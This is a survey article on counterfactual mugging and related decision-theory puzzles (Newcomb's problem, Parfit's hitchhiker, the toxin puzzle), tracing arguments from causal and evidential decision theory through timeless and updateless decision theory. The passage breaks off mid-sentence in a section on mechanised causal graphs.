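# Counterfactual Mugging and Related Decision Puzzles, in Theory and in Fiction

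## Predictors, updating and commitment: the ideas before 2006

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. A reliable predictor asks you for money because a coin fell one way. If the coin had fallen the other way, the predictor would have rewarded you, but only if you are someone who pays when asked. The puzzle took its present form in 2009, but most of its parts are older. Philosophers had argued about accurate predictors since 1969, and strategists had worried since the Cold War about threats that a rational person has trouble making.

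### A coin under a cup

A host tosses a fair coin under a cup and offers you a bet. If the coin shows heads you gain $20, and if it shows tails you lose $10. Assume you care only about money and value each dollar equally, so dollars can measure how good an outcome is for you (its utility). The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Betting has an expected utility of ½ × 20 − ½ × 10 = $5 and declining has an expected utility of $0, so you should bet.

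The one half in that sum is your prior, the probability you hold before a given observation. If the host lifts the cup before you answer and you see tails, you replace the prior with the probability conditional on what you have seen, which is zero for heads. This is called updating. The bet is now worth −$10, so you decline.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation you might make. Two possible observations and two possible actions give four policies. Under the prior, your expected winnings are $5 if you always bet, $0 if you never bet, $10 if you bet only when you see heads, and −$5 if you bet only when you see tails. The best policy is to bet when you see heads and decline when you see tails. You would do the same without a policy if you looked, updated and took the better action. The two methods agree because your winnings under heads depend only on what you do under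 heads, and likewise for tails, so you can choose the action for each observation separately.

They stop agreeing once somebody else responds to the policy itself. Suppose the host will pay you $8 now if you sign an enforceable contract to bet no matter what the cup hides. By the prior, signing is worth 8 + 5 = $13, which beats the $10 from the best policy without a contract. But if the coin shows tails, you will have to make a bet you would much rather refuse and will end up $2 poorer. Signing is a precommitment, which means you bind yourself in advance to an action you may later not want to take. In the puzzles that follow, somebody rewards a policy much as this host does, but there is no contract to sign.

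### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised Newcomb's problem, the best known of these puzzles, in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at Princeton, at a cocktail party he later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published the problem in 1969, partly in the hope that somebody would solve it so that he could stop returning to it. He returned to it in 1974 and again in 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008).

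You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone, or you may take both. Some time ago a being with an excellent record of forecasting such choices made a forecast about you. If it foresaw that you would take only the opaque box, it put the million inside, and if it foresaw that you would take both, it left the box empty. You know all this, and nothing you do now will change the contents. (Later writers usually call the being Omega and stipulate that it tells the truth. "The Predictor" will do as well.)

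| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the lower figure is $1,000 larger than the upper one, so you get more by taking both boxes, whatever the Predictor did. An act "dominates" another if it does better in every possible state of the world. A long-standing principle of choice is never to take a dominated act, which here means taking both boxes.

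The rival argument starts from the Predictor's record. People who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. Evidential decision theory (EDT) turns this into a rule: choose the act that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on doing it. If the states of the world are S₁, S₂ and so on, and u is utility, the value of an act A is

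V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ given A) × u(A and Sᵢ).

Let p be your confidence that the forecast is right, whichever act you choose. Then

V(one box) = p × 1,000,000

V(two boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case of p = 0.95, where taking one box has an expected value of 950,000 and taking two has an expected value of 51,000. The two values are equal at p = 0.5005, so EDT favours one box whenever p is higher than that, which requires a Predictor only slightly better than a coin toss.

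Causal decision theory (CDT) has a different rule: choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Its founders changed the probability in the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the change to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in print in 1978. Instead of the probability of a state given the act, one uses the probability that the state would obtain if one were to perform the act:

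U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, Sᵢ would obtain) × u(A and Sᵢ).

Your choice has no effect on a forecast already made. So the probability that the million is there, call it q, is the same number in both calculations:

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Two boxes win by $1,000 for every value of q, and expected utility falls back into line with dominance.

Which rule is right depends a good deal on when dominance reasoning is legitimate. It applies only where the states are independent of the acts. A student might argue that she should not study, because the effort is wasted whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it. Her mistake is to treat passing as fixed when studying makes it more likely. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that EDT and CDT require different kinds of independence. EDT requires that learning of the act leave the probability of the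 state unchanged. Newcomb's table fails that test, since learning that you will take one box makes the million very likely. CDT requires only that the act have no causal influence on the state, and the table passes. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the problem rejected the dominance argument because the probability of the million is not independent of the choice.

Two-boxers have a good reply. Suppose a friend who wants you to do well can see into the opaque box. Whether it is empty or full, she will want you to take both boxes, because that gets you the extra thousand. You know this without asking her, and it seems odd to act against the advice you know a better-informed friend would give.

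One-boxers reply that they end up richer than two-boxers. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis answered on behalf of the two-boxers that they never had the chance to get a million, because the money wasn't there when they chose. Gibbard and Harper had already concluded that if a good enough predictor chooses to reward irrationality, irrational people will be rich. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to air travel, where people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket won't make you rich.

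Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept Gibbard and Harper's moral, and concluded, with regret, that they do not. If the Predictor instead announced a million for anyone who makes whichever choice is irrational by the standard of EDT, the announcement would make that choice very good news and therefore rational by the same standard, so the story contradicts itself. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could reward what they count as irrational, unless it does so by surprise, and can keep regarding the two-boxers' poverty as a sign of error. Lewis called the result a standoff. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, in which 39 percent favoured two boxes and 31 percent favoured one.

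EDT wins the million in Newcomb's problem, but the same reasoning gives questionable advice in other cases. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns a gain of one unit of happiness to smoking and a loss of ten to cancer, and gives smokers an 80 percent chance of having cancer, against 20 percent for everyone else. EDT then values smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so it recommends giving up a harmless pleasure merely because it is evidence of cancer. Many people who would happily take one box in Newcomb's problem are reluctant to accept this advice.

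An exercise in the same book matters more for the later history. Before you choose, the Predictor threatens to show you what is in the opaque box unless you pay £100,000. EDT recommends paying. Once you have seen the contents and updated on them, your choice gives no further evidence about the million, so you will take both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. A good Predictor will have foreseen that and left the box empty. At 95 percent accuracy, you can expect about £51,000 if you are shown the contents, and £950,000 less the fee if you stay ignorant and take one box. An agent who follows EDT will thus pay a large sum to avoid free information, because it knows the information would lead it to take both boxes. The loss comes from updating, which EDT does just as CDT does.

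Defenders of CDT can agree that it pays to be a one-boxer. If you know that a Predictor is coming, you have good reason to develop a disposition to take one box, since that disposition will cause the prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist may hold that acquiring the disposition is rational but the act it produces is irrational. On this view, someone who arrives unprepared should take both boxes and regret not having prepared. The view is consistent, but it implies that a follower of CDT can have reason to become someone who will act against it.

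### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) described the same difficulty without a strange predictor. He imagines that his car breaks down while he is driving through a desert at midnight. The only other driver for miles stops, and Parfit offers a large reward for a lift home. He has no money on him, so he can pay only when they arrive. His blush or tone of voice always gives him away when he lies, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. The driver can see this too, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

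Parfit thought that the man who promises to pay could not simply decide to keep his promise, even though the decision would be worth a great deal to him. If he knows that he will act in his own interest when the time comes, and that paying will be against his interest, then he knows that he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. He could make the decision only if he were already a different sort of person.

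Parfit was criticizing the self-interest theory of rationality, which holds that it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. He did not think the hitchhiker case refuted it. Under the theory, your aim should be for your life to go as well as possible, so if being trustworthy serves that aim, you should become trustworthy if you can. The payment itself is still irrational. This is close to the causal theorist's position on Newcomb's problem and is open to the same objection.

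Later versions raise the stakes. In the one on the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* page, the traveller is dying of thirst, and the driver is a perfectly selfish expert at reading faces who will take him to town only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they arrive. The case is hard because the traveller decides whether to pay only after he has been rescued. A follower of CDT would reason in the city that nothing he does now can put him back in the desert, and would keep his money. The driver foresees this, so the agent dies in the desert, according to the page. A follower of EDT does no better, because once he has updated on being in the city, paying is no longer evidence about whether he will be rescued.

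If your life is worth $1,000,000 to you and the fare is $1,000, the sums match those in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the driver correctly predicts whether people will pay with probability p. Someone who would pay can then expect p × 999,000, and someone who would refuse can expect (1 − p) × 1,000,000. If the driver is right 80% of the time, these come to $799,200 and $200,000. The person who would pay does better unless the driver is hardly better than chance.

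If the traveller could precommit by signing an enforceable contract at the roadside, paying would become the better choice in town as well, and a selfish driver would take him. In the story no such contract is available, and he can offer only his character as assurance.

### Deterrence and the toxin

Threats have the same structure as the hitchhiker's promise, and nuclear deterrence was an alarming real example. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, had pointed out in the 1960s that someone trying to deter an opponent may do better by being irrational, having fewer options, or knowing less. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) examined the moral side through the case of a nation N facing a nuclear rival. N believes that only the threat of retaliation will prevent an attack, and that the threat will work only if N means it, because spies or leaks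 would expose a bluff. N also recognises that if the attack came anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity.

Kavka argued that in such a case it can be right to form the intention to do something that it would be wrong to do. This contradicts a principle he found, at least implicitly, in moralists from Abelard to Sidgwick, that it is wrong to intend what you know to be wrong. His explanation was that an intention can have effects apart from the act intended. Usually the only important effect of intending to do something is that you do it. A deterrent intention influences other people, and if it deters them, the occasion for the act never arises.

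Kavka's second paradox is that a fully rational and fully moral nation could not form the intention to retaliate, however good its reasons for forming it, because it would know that when the time came it would have conclusive reasons not to fire. It could pledge to retaliate, but in Kavka's view that would amount only to trying to intend it.

Nuclear war is a messy example. The intention is conditional, millions of lives are at stake, and one may doubt whether bluffing is so hard (Kavka himself thought that few real cases would meet all his conditions). *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) removes these complications. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money.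 A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink.

The money is harder to earn than it looks. You would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for a million, but by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can foresee that you will leave the vial alone, so you do not now intend to drink from it. Planning to intend tonight and change your mind in the morning does not help, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink. The usual remedy would be a precommitment. Kavka considered several, including a contract to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink, and hiring a hitman to kill you if you fail. The billionaire's agreement forbids them all, along with hypnosis and deliberate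 forgetting.

Kavka concluded that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, much as beliefs rest on evidence, so one cannot form them at will. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it, and only a reason to drink can produce the intention. Kavka also noticed a difference from Newcomb's problem. The scanner detects your state of mind at midnight and does not predict whether you will drink the next afternoon. His character looks for evidence that past winners were the people who went on to drink, which an evidential decision theorist could count as a reason to drink, but finds none.

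Most philosophers agree with Kavka that an ordinary rational agent could not earn the money just by deciding to, though *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that some disagree. David Gauthier, the notable dissenter, held that a rational person can form the intention and should then drink, because the right act tomorrow is the one that makes your life go best among those compatible with the commitment you sincerely made today. Edward McClennen also defended a link between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it, and Mele (1996) criticised both of them in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*. Gauthier's proposal assesses the whole plan instead of the single act. It also requires a person to swallow poison for money he already has, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that a reason for acting must lie in something the act can still achieve.

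### The plan and the act

In all of these cases, the best plan beforehand includes an act that looks bad when the time comes to do it. You leave $1,000 in a transparent box, pay a man who has already driven you home, or, with the money already in the bank, drink something that will make you ill. Retaliation after a nuclear attack is also such an act, but the threat to retaliate benefits a nation only if it prevents the attack, so a nation that has to retaliate has gained nothing from its threat.

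With the boxes, the ride and the toxin, the agent who carries out the plan actually gains something. If the Predictor was right, the one-boxer goes home with a million. The traveller is alive and a little poorer, and the drinker is rich and sick for a day. Each can weigh what he gave up against something he has. The bettor who signed the host's contract for $8 and then saw tails has no such gain. He is $2 worse off than if he had refused to sign, and the only argument for signing is that the coin might have shown heads before the host lifted the cup.

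## How the counterfactual mugging was posed, 2006 to 2009

Between 2006 and 2009, at least three people devised puzzles that put someone in as bad a position as that bettor, but without a contract. The best known comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which gave the puzzle its name.

### A transparent box and a beggar

In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher based his version on Newcomb's problem but made the box that may hold the $1 million transparent. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's summary, in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), the Predictor fills the box only if it foresees that you would leave the $1,000 behind whether you saw the box full or empty, and it errs 1 percent of the time. Drescher argued that you should leave the $1,000 even when you see that the box is empty.

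Suppose an error reverses what goes into the box. People who always leave the $1,000 find the million 99 times in 100, so their policy is worth $990,000. People who always take everything usually find the box empty, so their policy is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. (Taking the $1,000 only when the box is empty is worth $10,990.) But someone who follows the best policy and sees an empty box can work out that the Predictor has made a mistake, and he still leaves the $1,000 and goes home with nothing.

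Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, set his version in ancient Greece. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran described it in 2007, according to a later comment under *Counterfactual Mugging*. Every day a traveller meets either a beggar or a god. He may give the beggar a penny. The god gives him a gold coin, but only if he would have given a penny had he met a beggar instead. A selfish traveller who meets a beggar seems to have no reason to give up his penny, since the beggar will not repay him and no god is present.

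Von Korff's rule was to plan all your future decisions to maximise your expected utility as you judge it now, and then to stick to the plan. If gods and beggars are equally common, planning to give is better as long as a gold coin is worth more than a penny. Easwaran found this a very odd way to treat a beggar, though he granted that it seemed the best plan overall. Von Korff replied that if people could get food in no other way, they would notice that the generous were doing well, and generosity would spread. That is plausible, but it depends on the meetings being daily, so that a generous traveller soon receives real gold.

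### Nesov's coin

Nesov posted his version in March 2009 on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality. Omega comes to you and says it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega can work out how you would have answered even if it never asks. Do you pay?

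Yudkowsky first attributed the puzzle to Drescher, then added a note that Nesov had invented it independently. Drescher thought Nesov's version was better. In a comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an August 2009 post by the LessWrong writer Wei Dai, he observed that Nesov's Omega has to predict only one response and tells you how the coin landed. In Drescher's version, you have to infer the chance event from the empty box.

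Nesov's other stipulations remove easy reasons for paying or refusing. He made Omega perfectly honest, because anyone who told you this story in real life would probably be a con man. One commenter objected that someone who habitually paid would lose money on average if he often mistook con men for Omega. At these sums, the average gain from one genuine game covers the losses from about 49 swindles, so the objection depends on how common swindlers are. Another commenter suspected that such doubts cause much of the first impulse to refuse, because being told that you trust Omega doesn't make you trust it.

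The coin only needs to be fair as far as you know. Omega may know how it will land, or may even ask for your $100 now because of a toss it will make in a thousand years. But its decision to play must not depend on that knowledge. If Omega offered the deal only when it foresaw tails, you would have no chance of a reward, and being willing to pay would just cost you $100.

You also learn about the game only after the coin has landed. Nesov pointed out that with advance notice, you could have precommitted by signing a contract with a third party to lose $1,000 if you refused to give Omega the $100.

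The game is also played only once. When a commenter said that he would pay if there were going to be more tosses, Nesov answered that Omega leaves the galaxy as soon as the transaction is over, and he added to the post that you will never see Omega again. This removes the benefit that von Korff's travellers had.

Nesov's last stipulation was that the coin is deterministic, with the same result in nearly all worlds, and he told readers not to care about the few exceptions. He added this because of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some world. If Omega had tossed a quantum coin, a counterpart of yours in another world might really receive $10,000 because you are both the sort of person who pays, so your $100 would benefit someone. Drescher agreed that giving up the money is easier to justify in that case.

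It is hard to find a close everyday equivalent. One commenter imagined a sweepstakes company that comes to your house with its last two tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own, and it loses. Several readers thought you should pay Bob back. Others replied that you have a long friendship with Bob to protect and may want him to do the same again. The case for repaying Bob may therefore rest on reasons that don't apply to Omega. Unlike Omega's payout, Bob's purchase also did not depend on a prediction that you would repay him.

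Nesov explained in the comments that he wanted an example in which the decision he considered correct looks like losing. In Newcomb's problem, you can pretend that your choice settles what is in the box, choose the best outcome, and collect it. In the counterfactual mugging, you must choose the worse of the two outcomes still open to you.

### What paying is worth

Before the toss, a person who would refuse can expect nothing, because he gives no money on tails and receives none on heads. A person who would pay can expect

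0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Both sides agree that after tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. They disagree because those who would pay still give heads its prior probability of one half, while those who would refuse give it zero.

Nesov's Omega always forecasts correctly, but the case for a policy of paying needs much less than that. Let a be the probability that the forecast is right, for payers and refusers alike. On heads a payer gets the $10,000 with probability a. A refuser gets it with probability 1 − a, when Omega mistakes him for a payer. Writing E for the expected gain before the toss,

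E(pay) = 0.5 × a × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000a − 50

E(refuse) = 0.5 × (1 − a) × 10,000 = 5,000 − 5,000a.

Paying is the better policy when 5,000a − 50 is greater than 5,000 − 5,000a, which means Omega's accuracy, a, must exceed 0.505. If Omega is right 60 percent of the time, paying is worth $2,950 and refusing is worth $2,000. For a payment c and a reward R, the threshold is 0.5 + c/(2R), so a larger reward brings it closer to 0.5. A commenter on Nesov's post had found the same 50.5 percent threshold for a Newcomb's problem in which the large prize is 100 times the small one.

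The calculation assumes that Omega is equally good at recognising payers and refusers. If it is not, whether paying is the better policy depends on how much more often Omega rewards payers than refusers. Suppose that on heads it rewards a payer with probability x and a refuser with probability y. Paying is then the better policy when 5,000x − 50 > 5,000y, which means x must exceed y by more than one percentage point. If Omega predicted that everyone would pay, it would be right about every payer, but nobody would have a reason to pay, because refusers would be rewarded just as often. Dai included this condition in his model of the puzzle, where giving the money has to make a favourable forecast more likely "by a sufficiently large margin".

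The puzzle doesn't depend on Omega's generosity either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and the scoring gives him a reason to state it honestly. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. If the card is low and she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing.

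But if Bob knows that Alice shows her low cards, he will conclude that a card she hides is high, and she will lose a full dollar on it. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she always loses 25 cents. When she hides a low card, she loses 25 cents for the sake of the 75 cents she would have saved if the card had been high. Bob only has to know what kind of player Alice is, and he doesn't make her an offer or ask her for money.

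### What the theories recommend

Under CDT, you should refuse. Nesov stipulates that nothing else in reality will change as a result of what you do, so the only effect of paying is that you have $100 less. You already know that there is no reward, whereas a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem has to consider both a full box and an empty one.

Under EDT, you should also refuse, but for a different reason. Before you know how the coin fell, learning that you are someone who would pay is good news, because it makes the $10,000 likely if the coin shows heads. Once you have updated on tails, the probability of the reward is zero whether or not you pay, so paying is no longer evidence of anything good and costs you $100. The traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker lost his reason to pay in the same way once he was safe in town.

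CDT and EDT disagree if the story is changed slightly. Suppose Omega has already made its forecast and tossed the coin, but has not yet shown you the result. It asks whether you will bind yourself to pay if the coin turns out to be tails. Let q be the probability that its forecast about you was favourable. CDT treats q as fixed, so binding is worth 5,000q − 50 dollars and declining is worth 5,000q. It therefore recommends declining, which saves $50 on average. EDT treats binding as strong evidence that the forecast was favourable, so with a perfect Omega, binding is worth $4,950 and declining is worth nothing.

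| When you get the chance to bind yourself | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega makes its forecast | Bind | Bind |
| After the forecast, with the coin still hidden | Decline | Bind |
| After you have seen tails | Decline | Decline |

A follower of CDT stops wanting to commit himself to paying once the forecast has been made, while a follower of EDT still wants to until he sees how the coin landed.

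Repeating the game can change what CDT recommends. One commenter reasoned that being a payer is worth $4,950 per game. If there is a probability p of one more game, paying today is worth p × 4,950 − 100, which is positive once p is above about 2 percent. This assumes that paying today makes you more likely to collect in the next game, for example because Omega goes by people's records or because paying once strengthens a habit that Omega will detect. In either case, paying causes a future expected gain, so CDT recommends it when p is high enough.

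If today's payment has no such influence, a follower of CDT who expects Omega to come back should bind himself to pay in the later games but still keep his $100 today. Suppose he cannot bind himself, and Omega makes a fresh, accurate forecast for each of a known number of games. He will refuse to pay in the last game, because nothing follows it. Omega foresees this refusal, so paying in the second-to-last game would gain him nothing in the last, and he refuses in both. By the same reasoning, he refuses in every earlier game. He would pay more to an Omega that looked only at his past behaviour than to one that accurately foresaw his choices.

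Yudkowsky hoped to do better than both theories with timeless decision theory (TDT). *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary from August 2009, recommends choosing as though you controlled the output of an abstract computation. You are one place where that computation runs, and an accurate forecast of you must produce the same output. You therefore choose one box as if your choice also set the forecast, and the million is in the box. Yudkowsky's fuller account, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), also recommends taking one box but gives the same answer as CDT in cases like the smoking gene.

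In July 2009 Yudkowsky listed the counterfactual mugging among the problems he could not solve, though one might expect a follower of TDT to pay Omega. (Another was how ten selfish agents would divide a pie by majority vote when any winning coalition can be outbid.) In his version, Omega asks him for $1,000 if the coin lands heads, and gives him $1,000,000 if it lands tails and Omega predicts he would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is therefore worth $499,500. TDT lets him choose as if he were setting the forecast, since the forecast and his answer come from the same computation. But when Omega asks for the money, he already knows that the coin came up heads, and the forecast makes no difference to his winnings in that branch.

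Yudkowsky was sure that the right answer was to pay. An agent that expected to meet many such problems would rewrite itself to pay, so he thought paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, meaning the only one an agent could give without wanting to become a different kind of agent. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had fallen, and then act on that decision even though he did know. He admitted in his July post that he had no general procedure for doing this. Dai proposed one the following month, which became updateless decision theory (UDT).

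### If you made no commitment

Almost everyone agrees that if you can bind yourself before Omega makes its forecast, you should. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the corresponding claim about Newcomb's problem uncontroversial. He adds that binding yourself in effect turns your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan without deciding anything. If he is right, the value of a commitment does not show that paying is rational for someone like Nesov's victim, who made no commitment and still has to decide.

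A commenter on Nesov's post made the same distinction. He argued that you can precommit only before the toss, when the result is unknown. Omega comes to you afterwards, when you have information your earlier self lacked. If a rational person is supposed to update on new information, it would be irrational to act as though you were still that earlier self.

The argument for paying began with the regret you would feel if the coin had come up heads and Omega told you that you would have had $10,000 if only you were someone who paid. You would certainly wish that you were. A commenter concluded that you should want to be someone who pays when asked, and that you should therefore pay.

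A reply showed that this argument also supports bad bets by swapping the sums, so that Omega asks for $10,000 on tails and offers $100 on heads. If the coin came up heads, you would again wish you had been a payer, although the policy of paying is now worth −$4,950 and nobody would accept the bet in advance. The first commenter answered that it depends on how often each outcome occurs. He would want to be a payer if Omega asked for the $10,000 only once in a billion times and otherwise handed out $100. That repairs the argument, but only by weighting each regret by its probability before the toss, and the two sides disagree about whether those probabilities still matter after the toss.

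Yudkowsky joined the discussion with an argument from self-modification. He was working on AI systems that would remain stable if they could rewrite themselves, and he wrote that any agent who refuses to pay in such situations will change itself into one that pays. This gives an agent who expects the problem a good reason to change. It is less clear what reason it gives someone whom Omega takes by surprise, because changing now is too late to earn him anything from that game.

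Another commenter doubted that readers could still be taken by surprise, since anyone who reads the puzzle learns about the deal before meeting Omega and can commit immediately. If p is the probability that a reader will ever face the game, the commitment is worth p × $4,950, which is tiny but positive. It would be worth less if the reader also had to account for an opposing predictor that rewards refusers, which the commenters called No-mega. So a reader who agrees that he should have committed in advance has no excuse for not committing now. This argument doesn't cover someone who meets Omega without ever having heard of the game.

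A commenter called MBlume proposed that such a person should take any action to which their past self would have precommitted, given perfect knowledge and the person's present preferences. He soon saw that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin was going to land tails, and would have committed to nothing. The rule recommends paying only if the past self knows about the deal but not how the coin will land. Another reader thought this was the central issue. He would want to have committed to paying if he judged by what he would have known before the toss, but to refusing if he judged by what he knows when Omega asks. He asked which information he ought to use. The information he actually has seemed to him the natural choice, and using it leaves him $100 better off.

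## Choosing a policy before the evidence: updateless decision theory from 2009

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in August 2009. A UDT agent never discards a possible branch, whatever it observes. In the counterfactual mugging, it still gives heads its prior weight of one half after Omega has announced tails. Dai wrote up the proposal because he thought Yudkowsky was unlikely to publish TDT soon.

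### An agent as a program

*Towards a New Decision Theory* puts the reader in the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S. The input to S, called X, contains everything the agent remembers and perceives, and the output, Y, is the agent's decision. Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X instead of something else. Every program that runs S on that input will get Y, and so will any program that runs a different subroutine whose output always matches that of S, such as a perfect forecast of S.

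Dai then treats the physical world as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program its world is, so it keeps a list of candidates, a weight for each, and a utility function over the ways they might run. For every possible output it works out how all the programs would run if S gave that output on X, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule as

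EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

Here E ranges over complete histories of all the programs, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E occurs if the agent answers X with Y. Dai left M to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" because he did not know how an agent should estimate the logical consequences of its own output. The formula does not condition on having observed X; X is used only to identify where the agent's answer makes a difference.

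Dai wrote the mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100 and Omega asks for the money on heads. The table below uses Nesov's version, where Omega asks on tails, and assumes that Omega's forecast is perfect.

| Policy | Balance on tails (probability ½) | Balance on heads (probability ½) | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse when asked | $100 | $100 | $100 |

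Paying has the higher expected value, by $4,950. Seeing tails changes none of the entries in the table, so an agent that has seen tails still pays the $100. The LessWrong writer cousin_it argued informally in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) that your decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, which have equal weight, and that you gain more overall by agreeing to pay.

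### From outputs to policies

The rows of that table are policies, but the algorithm of August 2009 chose a single output for the input it had received, rather than a whole policy. This makes no difference in the mugging, because the agent has only one request to answer.

In February 2010 Dai found a case where it does. Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything. Copy 1 might ask what its choice implies about copy 2. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, by symmetry the same holds for B, and both options are worth nothing. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, and the other way round, both options are worth $10. The options tie in either case. Copy 1 breaks the tie by choosing A, copy 2 reasons the same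 way and also chooses A, and neither gets anything.

Dai's repair, which he called UDT1.1, is the procedure that most people now mean by UDT. The agent puts its observation aside and lists every policy it could follow. It computes the expected utility of each one under the prior, picks the best, and only then does what that policy prescribes for the observation it actually has. For a policy f, McAllister's formula becomes

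EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

If f* is the policy with the highest value, the agent responds to X with f*(X). As McAllister points out, calculating f* does not depend on the input, so an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat the calculation. The copies have four policies to compare. Two of them ("1 takes A and 2 takes B", and the reverse) earn $10 each. Since the copies run the same code, they choose the same policy.

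An agent that picks one output at a time can go wrong even without a tie. In an example on LessWrong's page *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin fallen the other way. If the agent expects its counterpart in the other outcome to take $10, it will take $10 as well. An agent that picks a policy for both outcomes takes $20 whichever way the coin falls. Dai explained in 2010, and again in a 2024 comment on *UDT1.01*, that he had assumed an agent would arrive at the best policy just by taking account of the logical links between its outputs. Choosing a policy directly solves the problem for copies with the same code and preferences, but Dai had no comparable method for agents with different preferences.

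### Why not updating usually looks like updating

An agent that never updates can still act as if it learns from evidence. Dai showed this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls, which are drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. A policy here assigns a prediction to every possible history of draws. The policy with the highest expected score under the prior always states the share of red balls among those left. In Dai's sample run, the draws began red, red, white, white, and the best predictions before the first five draws were 5/10, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7 and 3/6, the same numbers that an agent updating after every draw would have stated.

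The reason is the same as for the coin under the cup. It becomes explicit if you split the expected utility of a policy π by what the agent might observe:

EU(π) = P(o₁) × V(o₁, π) + P(o₂) × V(o₂, π) + …

V(o₁, π) is the average utility of following π in the worlds where the agent observes o₁. In the urn example, that average depends only on what π prescribes for o₁. Updating on o₁ simplifies the calculation by dropping the terms for other observations and dividing by P(o₁). Neither step changes which act is best in this case.

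In the mugging, V(heads, π) depends on what π prescribes for tails. If you drop the heads term after seeing tails, you leave the $10,000 out of the calculation, so the shortcut leads to a different act.

### Not updating and choosing a policy

UDT1.1 differs from CDT and EDT by evaluating policies instead of acts and by not conditioning on what the agent has observed. Descriptions of the theory often don't distinguish these two differences. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) provides a way to separate them.

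A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. To find the effect of an act, you set the value of its node, erase the arrows that lead into it, and follow the arrows that lead out. For each variable, a mechanised graph adds a second node, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of your decision is your decision rule, and if you make only one decision, that rule is your policy. An arrow leads from the rule to your act, and a chain of arrows leads from it to the Predictor's forecast, since a good forecast depends on what kind of agent you are.

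If D is the decision, R the rule and U the utility, CDT picks the act d that maximises

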